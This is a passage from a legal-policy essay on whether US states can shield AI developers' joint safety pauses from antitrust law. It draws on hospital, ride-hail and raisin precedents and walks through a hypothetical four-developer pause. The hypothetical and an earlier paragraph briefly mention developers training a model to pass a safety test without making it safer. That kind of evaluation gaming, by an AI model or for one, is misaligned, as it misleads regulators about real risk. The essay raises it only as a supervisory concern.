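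The hospital studies suggest that companies might then meet the limit officials can measure and make up the loss in ways officials don't measure. If a state limited the computing power used for training, developers could put more effort into improving their existing models with better tools or longer reasoning. If the state ended the pause once a model passed a test, developers might train the model to do well on that test without making it much safer. Mission's average cost cap had a similar flaw, and Vistnes's report on it came 16 years after the merger.

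Supervisors also depend on the companies they supervise for information. Ballad Health publishes its own quality scorecards, and complaints about breaches of the COPA go first to its compliance office. But Ballad also had to report to Medicare, which collects the same statistics from nearly every hospital in the country, so journalists and researchers could compare its performance with other hospitals'. No comparable body collects data from AI developers.

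In other respects an AI office would have an easier job. With access to a model, its staff could repeat a safety test to check the result, whereas nobody can repeat a year of hospital care. The office could also question several companies instead of one. A developer that had stopped training would fall behind a rival that secretly continued, so it would have a strong reason to report any sign of cheating. It would have no such reason to report a term of the agreement that raised prices for every developer's customers.

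## What does Seattle's ride-hail ordinance show about new technology markets?

The states that shielded hospitals and dentists had regulated those industries for decades. AI changes faster, so developers may claim that an old statute covers an agreement about a danger nobody had considered when the statute passed. Seattle made a similar claim about ride-hail apps and lost.

In December 2015, Seattle's city council passed an ordinance that let drivers for Uber, Lyft and similar companies bargain collectively. It applied only to independent contractors. Once most of a company's eligible drivers had chosen a representative, such as the Teamsters union, the company had to negotiate with it over equipment, background checks, pay and other subjects. If the talks failed, the dispute went to arbitration. An agreement needed a city official's approval to take effect, and it then covered all of the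 company's drivers.

### Why drivers who bargain need protection

Federal labor laws exempt ordinary unions from antitrust law, but courts have usually treated independent contractors as separate businesses, so contractors who agree on what they will charge may be fixing prices. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held their boycott illegal per se, although the fees were low and many people thought the cause was good.

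At least one appeals court has read the labor exemption more broadly. In a 2022 case about jockeys in Puerto Rico who refused to race because their fee was low, the First Circuit held that the exemption can protect independent contractors if the dispute is about pay for their labor. The First Circuit also covers Massachusetts, so drivers there could rely on the decision if state-action immunity failed. AI developers could not, because they sell products rather than their own labor.

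### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and an Uber subsidiary sued to block the ordinance. The trial judge suspended it in April 2017 but dismissed the case that August, ruling that the city was immune. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* (2018), holding that the ordinance failed both tests for immunity.

Seattle had a stronger statute than most defendants do. Washington's legislature declared in 1996 that cities could regulate for-hire transportation "without liability under federal antitrust laws". It also let them control the rates charged for rides. The city argued that the statute covered bargaining over drivers' pay.

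The court disagreed because Washington had authorized its cities to displace competition in fares but not in the fees drivers pay ride-hail companies for referring passengers. Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a ride, and the company keeps $5 and passes $15 to the driver. The statute let Seattle regulate the $20, but the drivers wanted to bargain over the $5, which the court treated as a referral fee. Justia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018) summarizes the objection as price-fixing of these fees by "private cartels of independent-contractor drivers".

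The legislature wrote its declaration more than a decade before Uber existed, so it could hardly have had a policy on what drivers should pay a ride-hail company. The distinction between those fees and passenger fares can still seem artificial, because a driver's income depends on both.

Seattle argued that it did not need state supervision, because *Hallie* exempts cities from that requirement. The Ninth Circuit held that the exemption did not apply, because drivers and companies, not the city, would set the fees. It cited a footnote in *Hallie* under which "active state supervision must be shown" when a private party does the regulating. Washington State had no role in supervising the ordinance.

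The city official could have gathered evidence, held hearings and rejected an agreement that did not promote safe, reliable and economical service. Under the ruling, this review did not meet the supervision test because the official worked for the city rather than the state. The arrangement might have passed if a state official had held the same powers and used them.

Fourteen states asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Their brief, which NAAG posted as *US Chamber of Commerce v Seattle amicus brief 14 states*, took no position on the ordinance. The states objected that the court had demanded too much detail in state statutes and too much state involvement in city regulation, and so had interfered with their freedom to govern through their cities. The footnote in *Hallie* makes the objection about state involvement hard to sustain. The objection about statutory detail is stronger, because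 the Supreme Court in *Omni* had let a city restrict billboards under zoning statutes that never mentioned them. The Ninth Circuit did not change its decision.

### How the case ended

The ruling took away Seattle's immunity, but no court ever decided whether the ordinance violated the Sherman Act. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle*, the city removed pay from the subjects of bargaining in 2019, and the ordinance never went into operation.

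Seattle then stopped trying to authorize an agreement and began setting pay itself. Its new plan required companies to pay drivers at least the equivalent of the city's minimum wage for large employers, plus expenses and benefits. In April 2020 the parties agreed to end the lawsuit, and Uber and Lyft promised to cooperate with the plan, according to the City of Seattle's *City, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Rasier LLC Agree to Dismiss Collective Negotiations* (2020). The Chamber kept the right to sue again if the city revived collective bargaining.

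A pay standard set by the city, like Berkeley's rent ceilings in *Fisher*, involves no agreement among rivals. Drivers therefore got higher minimum pay by city order, after more than four years of litigation had kept them from bargaining for it.

### Why a city is weaker than a state

A city can protect an agreement among private companies from antitrust law only if its state authorizes the restraint on competition and supervises it. A state legislature can authorize the restraint itself and assign the supervision to a state agency.

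Cities do have one advantage, which is that federal law protects them from antitrust damages. After *Boulder* denied that city immunity, local governments risked triple damages, and in 1984 a jury verdict against an Illinois county and village came to $28.5 million after tripling. The judge later set it aside, but Congress had already responded with the Local Government Antitrust Act of 1984. The Act bars plaintiffs from collecting antitrust damages or attorney's fees from a local government or from officials acting in their official capacity. It gives private parties the same protection from damages for official action "directed by" a local government.

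Under the Act, a plaintiff can still ask a court to stop a local program, and that was all the Chamber needed to keep Seattle's ordinance from taking effect. This suggests that the Act does not free cities to pursue anticompetitive schemes "with reckless abandon", contrary to Gott's (2025) complaint in *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity*.

The Act could still protect a company from damages. If a city ordered an AI developer to stop training a model and a customer sued, the developer would have a good argument that it owed no damages because the city had directed its conduct. The argument would be weaker if developers had written a pause agreement and the city had merely approved it. The Act does not cover state governments, so if a court found that a state had not properly supervised a pause, the developers could owe triple damages even though they had acted under a law passed by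 a higher level of government.

### Massachusetts and California try again

Supporters of driver bargaining next turned to the states. In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a bargaining law with 54 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Unionization and Collective Bargaining for Transportation Network Drivers Initiative (2024)*. The law's stated policy, in the text published by the Massachusetts Legislature, is "to displace competition with regulation" of drivers' terms of work. The law allows the companies to bargain as a group and requires the state's labor secretary to evaluate what the two sides negotiate.

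California followed in October 2025 with AB 1340, which covers more than 800,000 drivers (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Uber and Lyft had opposed the bill but agreed to back it in a deal that also lowered their insurance costs (Bloomberg Government, *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill*, 2025). Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

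| | Seattle, 2015 | Massachusetts, 2024 | California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who passed it | City council | Voters of the state | State legislature |
| State policy on competition | General law on for-hire transport | Express policy to displace it in drivers' terms of work | Express finding that the benefits of bargaining outweigh the harm to competition |
| Who reviews the agreement | City official | State labor secretary | State labor relations board |
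| Position in late 2026 | Abandoned without taking effect | Union certified in May; talks under way | Union recognized by September |

In Massachusetts, drivers must vote on any negotiated terms before the labor secretary reviews them, and the terms bind nobody until the state approves them. According to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*, either side could ask for a mediator starting November 18, 2026. *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026) reports that on November 17 the two sides were still arguing about how companies deactivate drivers' accounts, and drivers were planning a rally.

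Leathley (2026) reported in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* that California's board has recognized the state's drivers' union. Not all drivers in San Diego supported the union, according to Aere (2026) in *California Uber, Lyft drivers set to form union*.

### Does AB 1340 merely declare immunity?

Gott, an antitrust lawyer, argues that California has repeated Seattle's mistake at the state level. Under AB 1340, the state-action exemption "shall apply" to the bargaining, which Gott considers the kind of bare declaration that *Parker* ruled out. In Gott's view, the law lets private parties fix pay under the label of regulation, making it a hybrid restraint like New York's liquor-pricing law in *324 Liquor*. Gott describes the state board's role as "administrative, not substantive" and thinks a court could strike down the law before any agreement exists.

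The declaration would not be enough on its own. But the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) also creates a review process, which Gott's description leaves out. The companies and the union must submit any agreement to the Public Employment Relations Board, a state agency that normally handles disputes between public employers and unions. The board's general counsel must check whether:

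- the agreement covers the required subjects and contains no prohibited terms;
- it advances the policy goals in the statute;
- it has "anticompetitive effects on the industry beyond those contemplated by this act"; and
- it resulted from fair negotiation or arbitration.

The general counsel can demand more information and must recommend approval or rejection of the agreement, with a written explanation, normally within 60 days. The board then has 21 days to issue a final order. If the board does not act, the agreement does not take effect, and any later change also needs approval. Officials can therefore veto the agreement's substance, a power Oregon's officials lacked in *Patrick*, and the parties cannot rely on official inaction the way the title insurers did in *Ticor*.

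The legislature also left each company exclusive control over its own pricing, software and algorithm, so an agreement on drivers' pay would not authorize Uber and Lyft to set fares together. They would still learn something about each other's costs in the negotiations.

Gott's criticism is stronger on how the board will judge pay. The statute gives no standard for when pay is too high and does not require the board to study the companies' costs and revenues. The board could approve a pay scale after checking little more than the procedure, and a court might then treat the case like the Kentucky movers' case. An agreement can also bind smaller companies over their objections if companies with 80 percent of rides, including the two largest, accept it. The board will need to examine closely whether such terms help Uber and Lyft keep out competitors.

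The statute itself would be difficult to challenge under *Rice*, because the board might do its job well. Kate Andrias, a Columbia law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Uber Drivers Seek Voter Approval to Unionize in Massachusetts*, thinks federal law allows driver bargaining if a state enacts and supervises it. The law firm Littler expects a challenge to the Massachusetts law and doubts that the law's antitrust exemptions are secure.

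As of early December 2026, no court was reported to have ruled on whether either law confers immunity. Neither state was reported to have approved an agreement, so officials had not yet produced the record of actual review that *Ticor* requires.

Hanley and Callaci are more optimistic than Gott. They work at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. In *A Roadmap to Sectoral Bargaining Through Parker Immunity*, they argue that states can authorize workers and employers to set standards together for a whole industry if legislators design the law carefully. To pass the first test, a state would explicitly authorize joint standard-setting by statute instead of relying on a general power to regulate the industry. To pass the second, it would keep officials in charge of the standards the parties propose.

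Their historical model is the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which industries wrote codes of fair competition. They call it a serious but imperfect attempt at democratic control of markets. The precedent is awkward, since the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935, partly because Congress had given away too much lawmaking power. But that ruling concerned limits on Congress, not on the states.

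### Could San Francisco protect an AI pause?

A local pause law in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, would face all the problems that Seattle's ordinance did. California has not authorized its cities to let AI developers restrain competition, and a city office could not provide the state supervision that a private agreement needs.

San Francisco is also worse placed than Seattle because of state law. Washington had given its cities power over for-hire transport, whereas California's SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore probably could not order a pause either, although Seattle's switch from bargaining to a pay standard shows why an order would otherwise be attractive. The city could ask the legislature for a state law.

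A state statute could still become outdated. Suppose a legislature passed the third sample clause discussed earlier, which lets developers agree to suspend the "training or release" of a dangerous model. A few years later, the main danger might come from models that developers have already trained and use only internally, running thousands of copies to do research. An agreement to limit the number of copies would restrict neither training nor release. Developers could argue that it served the same purpose as the agreements the legislature had approved, but the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument from Seattle about fares and fees.

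The legislature could reduce this risk by adding internal use to the clause and letting a state office work out the details, as Mississippi let its commission do with trucking rates. A clause covering any agreement to reduce AI risk would be too vague to solve the problem. When developers began to compete in a way the statute did not cover, they would have to ask the legislature to amend it before agreeing to stop.

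## What would a qualifying state AI law contain?

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published on September 29, 2026, eleven days after the subscribers filed *Buist*, argued that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The cases since *Parker* support that conclusion, because a state doesn't need permission from Congress to replace competition with its own regulation. But this authority doesn't protect developers until a legislature uses it, and by early December there were no reports that any legislator or governor had taken up the proposal.

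Some legislators have asked for something close to what a qualifying law would contain. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* that legislators from California, Illinois and New York called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" on September 4. Developers and policymakers would negotiate a shared pace of development, and independent third parties would verify that the developers kept to it. Mills mentions no antitrust protection, although a shared pace would need some. Legislators would have to pass a statute to provide that protection, because joining the negotiations would not be enough.

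### The parts of the statute

The table lists what such a statute should contain. The time limits are illustrative, and the Office of AI Safety is again hypothetical.

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Competition gives developers reason to train and release dangerous models too early, and the state intends to displace it for those models | Shows the state's intent and gives officials a standard to apply |
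| Permitted subjects | Warnings about failed tests; suspension of training, release and internal use; inspections; penalties for cheating; conditions for resuming work | Authorizes each restraint by name |
| Excluded subjects | Prices, wages, hiring, customers, and release dates of models outside the pause | Keeps side deals outside the state's policy |
| Supervisor | A state official with no financial interest in any developer | Keeps the decision out of private hands |
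| Prior approval | No restraint takes effect until the Office issues a written order with reasons | Shows that the state made a decision |
| Power to modify | The Office can change, suspend or end an agreement at any time | Gives the state control of the substance |
| Deadlines | The Office decides within 45 days, and silence counts as refusal | Prevents both endless delay and automatic approval |
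| Expiry | An approval lapses after two years, and a pause after 90 days unless the Office renews it | Forces officials to look at new evidence |
| Records | The Office keeps transcripts, test results and its own analysis for seven years | Gives the developers evidence for a later lawsuit |
| State antitrust exemption | Conduct that follows the order does not violate the state's own antitrust law | Closes a gap that federal immunity leaves open |

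The findings would give officials a standard for judging an agreement, but they would not protect anyone on their own, since *Parker* held that a state cannot create immunity just by declaring conduct lawful. To be useful as a standard, they would have to say more than that AI is dangerous. For example, if the legislature found that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon should stay off the market until its developer has fixed the problem, the Office could check whether a proposed pause covers such models and ends once they are fixed.

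The list of permitted subjects needs the most care. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring "legitimate collaboration" on AI security risks. A state that wants to confer immunity must specify which collaboration is legitimate. The table therefore names internal use, which the earlier sample clause omitted.

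A legislature could in principle let developers fix prices during a pause, as California once did for wine. Excluding prices from the permitted agreements makes the statute easier to defend politically. It also means that a developer caught in a side deal on prices could not claim to have been carrying out the state's policy, because the policy would forbid the deal.

Records of the state's review have to last because private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for antitrust damages. By the time they sue, the official who approved the pause may have left, and the developers would have to prove what he or she reviewed.

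The law needs a separate clause for talks before approval, because developers cannot draft a joint agreement without meeting. Under the Defense Production Act's rules for voluntary agreements, a federal official chairs the meetings at which companies develop an agreement, and there must be a verbatim transcript. A state could require the same. It could also make each developer send its release plans to the Office separately, so that developers do not exchange business secrets at the meetings.

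### The state's own antitrust law

State-action immunity is an interpretation of the Sherman Act, so it does nothing about claims under state law. California's Cartwright Act, for example, forbids many of the same agreements and also allows triple damages. It even lets indirect purchasers sue, such as a business that buys access to a model through a cloud company, whereas federal law generally reserves damages for direct purchasers. Without an exemption, a customer or the state's attorney general could sue developers in state court for carrying out an agreement that another state office had approved. The developers would reply that the newer and more specific statute prevails over the older one. They might well win, but one sentence in the statute would spare them the argument:

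> Conduct that an approval order expressly covers, while the order is in force, does not violate this state's antitrust or unfair competition laws, and an agreement approved in the order is not void as a restraint of trade.

The last phrase deals with the separate problem of enforcing a penalty against a participant that cheats. California voids contracts that restrain anyone from carrying on a lawful business, though the state's supreme court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should apply a rule of reason to such restraints in contracts between companies. Without the phrase, developers could not be sure that a court would enforce the penalty.

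The exemption should be no wider than the order. If it covered every "agreement to reduce AI risk", the state's attorney general might be unable to act against a side deal, and a plaintiff in federal court could cite that as proof that the state was not supervising the developers. Even a well-drafted exemption would not affect the antitrust laws of other states.

### Four developers file an agreement

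To see how the parts would work together, suppose the statute takes effect on January 1, 2028, and four invented developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, want to agree on a pause. On January 10 they notify the Office that they intend to draft an application. They meet four times over the next six weeks, with an official in the chair. On March 1 they file these terms:

- A developer whose model scores 20 percent or more on the Office's biological-weapons test must tell the Office and the other three within 24 hours.
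- All four then stop training and releasing new models for up to 12 months.
- Work resumes when all four agree.
- A developer that breaks the pause pays the state $100 million.
- During the pause, none of the four advertises to the others' customers.

*Noerr-Pennington* protects the joint application, even if the Office later refuses it. The developers also have a good claim to state-action immunity for discussing the permitted subjects at the meetings, because the statute authorizes the meetings and an official supervises them. The advertising clause is not a permitted subject, so the official should have stopped the discussion when the clause came up.

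State-action immunity does not yet protect a joint decision to hold back a model. Suppose that in February, executives at Alder and Cedar agree by phone to delay their spring releases until the Office rules. This agreement restricts output, no official has reviewed it, and a later approval will not apply retroactively. A subscriber's lawyer would ask for the phone records and compare the companies' release schedules from before and after the meetings began. If Alder had instead decided on its own to wait, it would have broken no law, but it would have to explain why it did so in a month when it was meeting its competitors. A dated internal memo giving its own reasons would help.

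### The Office changes the terms

The Office publishes the application on March 3 and holds a hearing on March 29. A hospital chain that relies on Cedar's models objects that 12 months is too long. Meanwhile, the Office's staff run the test on eight existing models. Biologists judge that seven give no useful help with a weapon, and all seven score below 12 percent. The eighth gives useful help and scores 24 percent. The staff conclude that 20 percent is a sensible threshold.

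On April 14, a day before its deadline, the Office approves the agreement with four changes.

| Term | Developers' proposal | Office's order | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All new models | Models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, unless they score below 5 percent | Harmless models need not stop |
| Length | 12 months | 90 days, with one possible renewal of 60 days | Developers expect to need about three months for safeguards |
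| Resuming work | Unanimous vote | The Office finds that the failed model, with safeguards, scores below 5 percent on tasks its developer has not seen | One rival could have kept the others waiting |
| Advertising | None to one another's customers | Removed | The statute excludes customers |

The developers accept the changes, and the agreement takes effect on May 1 for two years.

An opponent of the scheme might argue that federal law preempts the state statute itself. Gott has already made much of this argument in the case against AB 1340, writing that a state may regulate but may not negate a federal statute for the benefit of private companies. Gott also cites the Ninth Circuit's remark in the Seattle case that state-action immunity is "a defense to preemption". On this reasoning, if the immunity fails, the developers lose their defense and federal law also displaces the state statute.

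The challenge should fail here. Gott accepts that a state is in a stronger position than a city, and the *Rice* test for striking down a statute on its face is hard to meet when the Office can reject or rewrite any agreement.

The plaintiff would do better to attack the order. The developers proposed the 20 percent threshold and the Office adopted it, so the plaintiff could compare the Office to the Kentucky official who accepted the movers' rate increases. In response, the developers would cite the scores of the eight models and the biologists' findings.

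### A model fails

On September 5, 2028, Birch's new model scores 31 percent. Birch tells the Office and the other developers the same day, as the order requires. The Office repeats a quarter of the tasks, gets a score of 29 percent and confirms the failure on September 8. The pause begins that day and can last until December 7.

The order protects Birch's warning, but no approved pause is in force for the first three days. During that time, any of the four may stop work on its own. If they all promised one another on a conference call to stop early, the order would not protect that promise. A plaintiff would have little to gain from suing over three days, unless the call also covered something else.

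From September 8 the immunity covers the pause, the inspections and the penalty for cheating. Without it, if the four developers have 60 million American subscribers and a jury decides that the delay cost each subscriber $1 a month for three months, the loss would be $180 million and the award after tripling would be $540 million. With that much at stake, a subscriber's lawyer would look hard for any period when officials stopped supervising the agreement.

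The statute should require a review halfway through each pause so that the lawyer cannot make that argument. At the October 23 review, the Office finds that Alder's new coding model scores 2 percent and exempts the model. If officials had skipped this review, the developers would find it hard to rely on the Supreme Court's tolerance in *Ticor* for an "infrequent lapse", because this is the only pause the Office has ever supervised.

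The exemption allows Alder to release the coding model but does not require it to. If Alder promised Dogwood to withhold the model until December, that promise would not have state-action immunity, because the Office had just decided that the danger did not justify withholding it.

Cedar and Dogwood then make a more serious mistake. They agree to raise their subscription prices by $2 a month for three months because neither expects a better rival product before December. They have 5 million subscribers between them, so the overcharge is $30 million, which is tripled to $90 million in damages. Each company is liable for the whole amount, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a company that pays it cannot make the other contribute. Executives could also face prosecution.

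Alder and Birch should keep their immunity for the pause if they had no part in the price agreement. A plaintiff would still try to describe everything as one conspiracy among four companies, citing how often they had met. The transcripts would then help Alder and Birch, provided they attended no meetings other than the transcribed ones.

On November 20, Birch submits its model with new safeguards. The model scores 3 percent on the original tasks but 9 percent on tasks Birch has not seen, which suggests that Birch partly trained it to pass the test. The pause continues. On December 4, a revised version scores 4 percent on another set of unseen tasks, and the Office ends the pause after 87 days.

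The protection for holding back models ends on the same day. If the four developers agreed to wait until January and announce their new models together, that would be a new agreement that no one had approved. Each may still decide on its own to wait. In January the Office publishes a final report, including what happened to prices, and seals the sensitive test results. Subscribers would have until December 2032 to sue over the last days of the pause, and the Office would have to keep its records until the end of 2035.

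### Would a direct order be simpler?

Before the Office could approve the agreement, it had to choose a test, a failing score, the models covered, a maximum length and a condition for resuming work. An agency that has made these choices knows nearly everything it would need to order developers to stop.

If the legislature had given the Office that power, it could have sent orders to all four developers as soon as Birch reported its result, and to a fifth developer that had never joined the agreement and was free to keep training. As in *Fisher*, the companies would have needed no immunity. A missed review in October would have been poor administration but would not have exposed anyone to triple damages. The price agreement between Cedar and Dogwood would still have been illegal.

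California may try this approach. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. The bill would cap the computing power that large frontier developers use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Developers would also publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package from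 the same day that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

Some opponents of an antitrust exemption also support direct limits like these. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*, the plaintiffs in *Buist* argue that governments should set binding safety rules, with public accountability. One of the antitrust specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, arguing that the major developers lack the incentive to keep their models safe, and called for regulation in advance instead.

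An order also has weaknesses. A developer that thinks the emergency services office has exceeded its powers or misread the evidence can challenge the order in state court, and one that never consented has more reason to do so. Officials also have less help in getting the terms right. The office would need to know each quarter how much computing power a lab can use before the danger grows, and the labs would be the main source of that information. If the office adopted a cap that the five labs had worked out among themselves, the order would become a hybrid restraint like New York's liquor-pricing law, and the labs would need immunity after all.

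Some parts of a pause also depend on cooperation that a state cannot easily compel. Birch's competitors would benefit from learning which safeguards lowered its score. Birch could agree to share those safeguards, but a state that forced it to do so might face a claim that it had taken the company's trade secrets. Developers may also trust a pause more if their own engineers can inspect other developers' training runs.

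The best design may therefore combine the two. The state would order the stop, and the developers would agree on warnings, inspections and shared safeguards, subject to the Office's review. Such terms carry much less antitrust risk than a limit on output, so the developers would have far less to lose if a court later found a fault in the review.

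## Can one state protect an agreement that covers the whole country?

One state can probably protect a nationwide pause from federal antitrust claims, because *Parker* protected a California program whose costs fell mostly on people outside the state. But other states can still enforce their own antitrust laws, and the Constitution limits how far one state may control business in another.

### Raisins for the whole country

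Between 90 and 95 percent of California's raisins left the state, so most of the people who paid more because of the 1940 program had no vote there. The U.S. Supreme Court noted these figures but still held that the Sherman Act did not apply, and its reasoning on that point did not depend on where the raisins went.

The Court then asked whether the program violated the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts have long read the clause as also restricting state laws on subjects where Congress has not acted, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. The raisin program survived for several reasons, and only some of them would help an AI law. It regulated sales by growers to packers inside California, before the raisins were ready to cross a state line. The Court saw the glut of raisins as a problem "local in character". The program also matched federal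 policy, because a federal corporation had lent the raisin district $5,146,000 on condition that California adopt the program.

A pause on training in San Francisco resembles the raisin program because the restrained activity takes place inside the state. A pause on release is harder to defend because developers sell directly to subscribers everywhere. The Court said that states may regulate for the "safety, health and well-being of local communities", which covers much of the purpose of a pause. But few people would call the danger from frontier models local, and no federal agency has backed a state-supervised pause.

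*Southern Motor Carriers* adds little on this point, because each of the four commissions approved rates only for trips within its own state. A subscriber in Ohio might therefore argue that California can displace competition for Californians but not for Ohioans. Whatever that argument's merits as policy, *Parker* gives it little support, because Ohioans also bought the California raisins at issue in that case.

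### Other states' antitrust laws

Suppose California approves a 90-day pause, and the attorney general of Texas sues the developers under Texas antitrust law. The developers could not rely on *Parker* alone. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not displace state laws allowing indirect purchasers to recover damages, which federal law generally denies them. The decision settled that state antitrust law can impose liability where federal law does not.

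The law is much less settled on whether a Texas court would accept California's approval as a defense. The Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the laws of the others, but a state need not set aside its own statute on a subject it has power to regulate. The Supreme Court said so in *Pacific Employers Insurance v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1939), when it let California apply its own compensation law to a Massachusetts worker injured in California. Texas has at least as strong an interest in what Texans pay as California had in that case.

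The answer may depend on the wording of each state's law. The Texas statute does not prohibit conduct that is exempt from federal antitrust law, apart from some insurance business, and the developers would argue that *Parker* immunity is an exemption. The attorney general would reply that the statute separately protects conduct approved by Texas or federal agencies and does not mention the agencies of other states. Many states tell their courts to follow federal antitrust decisions, which gives developers a similar argument. That argument is less persuasive because the Court in *Parker* considered whether Congress meant to restrain state governments, not whether a state like Texas meant to excuse private companies that had California's permission.

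Developers can more easily defend their conduct under the antitrust law of the state that approved it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sanders v. Brown* (2007), a smoker claimed that California had broken its own antitrust law by helping cigarette companies raise prices. The court answered that the legislature could hardly have violated its own statutes by passing another one. That reasoning would not apply to a claim under Texas antitrust law, because the Texas legislature did not pass the California statute.

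Developers could also argue that state antitrust laws should not apply to a pause because it needs uniform national rules. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to apply those laws to the rule that tied baseball players to their teams, partly because a national league needs such uniformity. California's supreme court declined to apply the state's antitrust law to professional football on similar grounds in 1983. A pause needs uniform rules at least as much as a league does. But baseball already had a federal antitrust exemption that Congress had left in place for decades, and AI has no comparable exemption.

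If a suit succeeded, the developers might be able to afford the damages. In a state with 5 million subscribers, a loss of $1 a month each for three months would be $15 million, or $45 million where state law allows triple damages. An injunction could do more harm. If a Texas court ordered a developer based there to stop taking part in the agreement, the other developers would have to decide whether to keep waiting while a rival trained.

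It also matters which state approves the pause. In *AT&T Mobility v. AU Optronics* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that California's antitrust law can cover purchases made in other states if more than a trivial part of the conspiracy took place in California. If New York approved a pause that the developers had negotiated in San Francisco, a plaintiff could try to sue under California law on behalf of customers across the country. Companies based in California should probably seek California's approval first.

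A US state's approval can't protect developers from foreign competition law either. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for an agreement that restricts competition in Europe.

### From beer to pork

An opponent might challenge the state's AI statute itself under the dormant Commerce Clause, which mainly bars states from discriminating against businesses from other states. A California statute that exempted local labs from a pause but applied it to a Texas competitor would be highly vulnerable to this challenge.

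For a long time, state laws that treated in-state and out-of-state businesses alike also seemed vulnerable if they controlled conduct in other states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. A brewer that wanted to cut its price in Massachusetts had to consider its Connecticut price first. The Court asked whether the law's practical effect was "to control conduct beyond the boundaries of the State" (quoted in a 2004 tobacco decision on Justia) and what would happen if every state passed a similar law. Taken literally, this test would invalidate a California pause that delayed a new AI model in Ohio.

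The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the literal reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were confined too tightly to turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most compliance costs fell first on companies in other states. Producers estimated a 9.2 percent rise in costs at the farm, according to the opinion on FindLaw. They argued that *Healy* and two older cases had created an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere.

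All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the three older laws had discriminated against sellers from other states, and that many state laws, perhaps most, influence what people do outside the state. He did not rule out a challenge to a law that directly regulates dealings wholly outside the state between people with no connection to the state. A careful AI statute would therefore cover only developers that operate or sell in the state.

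The pork producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. They lost on this too, but the justices disagreed about why:

| Justices | Was the burden on interstate commerce substantial? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? |
|---|---|---|
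| Gorsuch and Thomas | No | No |
| Sotomayor and Kagan | No | Yes, if the burden were substantial |
| Barrett | Yes | Not in this case, because the two were too different to compare |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson | Yes | Yes; they would have sent the case back |

Five justices thought that costlier pork could amount to a substantial burden, and a nationwide delay in new AI models would presumably be a heavier one. The state would answer that a pause protects its residents' lives, which is a more familiar state interest than the welfare of pigs in Iowa. But under *Pike*, courts weigh local benefits, and most of the people a pause protects live elsewhere. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, Justice Kavanaugh added that laws like Proposition 12 might also raise questions under other clauses, including full faith and credit.

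### Can a developer split a training run by state?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues that the pork decision does not fit AI. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025), Frazier points out that farmers can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, whereas developers do not train a separate model for each state. If one state changes how a model is trained, the product changes for the whole country. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier adds that new pig pens are affordable but that a second frontier model just for the Bay Area would be "a billion dollar undertaking".

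This is largely right about training but less so about release, because a company can withhold a finished model from customers in one state, as companies sometimes withhold products from whole countries. A ban on releases to Californians alone would look a lot like Proposition 12, and it would do little for safety if the same model were on sale in Nevada.

The legal consequences are smaller than Frazier suggests. The majority in *Ross* rejected the "almost per se" rule as a matter of law and set aside the factual question of what Proposition 12 did to out-of-state producers, so a technical difference between pigs and models does not bring the rule back. Gorsuch discusses separate herds later, in a part of his opinion that only three other justices joined. He says producers can keep separate herds, give all their pigs more space or leave the California market. An AI developer would lose the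 first choice but keep the other two. Frazier's distinction matters mainly under *Pike*, where it makes the burden look heavier. That could decide a case because the justices are so divided.

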